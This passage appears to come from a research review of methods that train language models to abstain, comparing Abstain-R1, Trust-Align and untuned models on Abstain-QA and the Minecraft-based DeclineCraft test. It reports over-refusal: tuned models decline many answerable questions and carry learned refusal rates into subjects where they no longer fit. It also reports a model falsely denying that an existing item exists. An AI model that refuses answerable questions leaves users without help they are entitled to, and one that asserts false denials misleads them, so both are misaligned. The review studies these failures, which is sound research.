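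On a flawed problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a small grading model judges that the explanation matches the reference. On a solvable problem, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. Like Song and colleagues' reward, this reward trains the model to notice defects in questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

Liang and colleagues tested Abstain-R1 on Abstain-QA, which neither stage of training had used. Its answerable and unanswerable multiple-choice questions come from three sources, one of which covers Carnatic music, a tradition that rarely appears in training text. The table shows the base model's figure first, then Abstain-R1's.

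| Source | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 35.4% → 38.9% | 39.7% → 45.5% | 20.1% → 20.4% |
| MMLU | 4.6% → 2.6% | 15.0% → 14.6% | 56.7% → 57.7% |
| PopQA | 8.6% → 12.0% | 35.8% → 60.6% | 77.6% → 77.4% |

The model improved substantially only on PopQA, where it declined 25 more unanswerable questions per hundred and only 3 more answerable ones. On Carnatic music, it declined more of both kinds but still hardly distinguished between them. On MMLU, almost nothing changed. According to the paper's text, refusals of unanswerable MMLU questions rose, but its table shows a slight fall. On SelfAware, the refusal rate for unanswerable questions rose from 82 to 91 per cent, again without a check on answerable ones.

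An ablation that removed the supervised stage, so that the model trained only on maths, gives stronger evidence that refusal carries over to other subjects. On the researchers' own test of eight subjects, this model declined 65 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 9 per cent for the base model. Judging from the per-subject scores, maths makes up about a third of that test. Even if the model declined every unanswerable maths problem, it must have declined nearly half of the others, compared with about 11 per cent for the base model. Its refusals of answerable questions also fell, from 19 to 12.5 per cent.

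The ability to explain why a question was unanswerable did not carry over. The maths-only model correctly explained the problem in only 8.5 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55 per cent for the full version, so a model that says "I don't know" to a flawed question may not have identified the flaw.

### An independent test on new Minecraft content

All of these tests come from the groups that trained the models. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) provide an independent test in *DECLINECRAFT*. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and gave models passages from its wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of these questions, 300 depend on pages created after that date. One is how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The older pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the search returns relevant text that doesn't contain the answer.

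A response counts as a correct abstention only if the model admits that it doesn't know. Qwen3 32B instead replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item" and so gives 0 points. The item exists, and the researchers count such denials separately. Benchmarks that ask about invented animals can't detect this mistake, because denying that the animal exists is correct there.

The researchers compared Abstain-R1 and two models from Trust-Align, a method that trains models to answer from retrieved documents or refuse, with the models they were trained from. After Trust-Align training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly abstained on 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 per cent, but attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones. All three tuned models abstained more often, attempted fewer answerable questions and gave fewer right answers than the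 models they started from.

This is better than random refusal. If the original model had declined questions at random until it had declined 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable ones, it would have attempted at most 17 per cent of the answerable ones. Yet Thakur and colleagues conclude that tuning only moved the models along the trade-off that untuned models already show. Matching that trade-off is easy at such a low attempt rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers did not tune to abstain, correctly declined 87.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 78.7 per cent of the answerable ones. It is a far more capable model, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a system than for judging the effect of the tuning.

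The test conditions also differ from those in which the tuned models learned to refuse. Thakur and colleagues note that Abstain-R1 uses its own prompt template, so its comparison with the base model changes the prompt as well as the weights. Its reinforcement learning also used maths problems without retrieved passages. Trust-Align's own evaluation requires models to answer only from the supplied documents, while DeclineCraft lets them use what they remember, so a Trust-Align model may decline questions that it could have answered from memory. The search also failed to return the passage behind an answerable question in 9 per cent of cases, which makes some refusals reasonable, but this accounts for at most a small part of the 56 per cent that Trust-Align's 3B model declined.

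### Variety, refusal labels and the cut-off

The evidence for varied training is weaker than the claim of a general skill suggests. Liang and colleagues added examples from 12 datasets in their supervised stage and tested on the same datasets, which should have favoured the varied training. Compared with training on maths alone, it raised refusals of unanswerable questions by 3 points and refusals of answerable ones by 8. It greatly improved the models' explanations but not their choice of which questions to refuse. Variety in format has better support, since Rath found that a mix of formats kept models from choosing "Cannot be determined" every time it was an option. Variety of subject may still matter for missing facts, but neither experiment tested this.

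How often a model refuses depends mainly on the share of "I don't know" labels in its training data. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable problems out of training, the model declined 4 per cent of the unanswerable test questions and 0.5 per cent of the answerable ones. With those problems included, it declined 68 and 20 per cent, and its accuracy on answerable questions was 10 points lower. Removing the one-point penalty for refusing a solvable problem raised the refusal rates to 82 and 36 per cent. A model can carry a refusal rate learned this way over to subjects where it is no longer appropriate, as Zhang and colleagues' 3B model did on new ParaRel subjects.

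Recalibrating the cut-off has the best evidence, though only for systems that produce a score. The fixed direction for judging passages lost only 2 points on new datasets when its cut-off was reset. R-Tuning's padded form also needs a cut-off, but average precision doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies, so the results on new subjects assume that someone will choose a suitable one. A model trained by replacement also needs a suitable cut-off if its developer uses the probability of a refusal to decide when it abstains, as Jain and colleagues did with their refusal tokens.

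A cut-off at the median works only when the model knows about half of the questions. Cheng and colleagues labelled only a quarter of the Natural Questions test as known. Even if a system ranked every known question above every unknown one, a median cut-off would let it answer 25 known and 25 unknown questions per hundred, and it would get many of the unknown ones wrong. Choosing a better cut-off requires an estimate of the share of questions the model knows in the new subject. That takes a sample of questions with reference answers, perhaps a few hundred, like the 500 behind Terven and colleagues' simpler filter. Such a sample is easy to get for trivia but much harder to get for the questions users ask.
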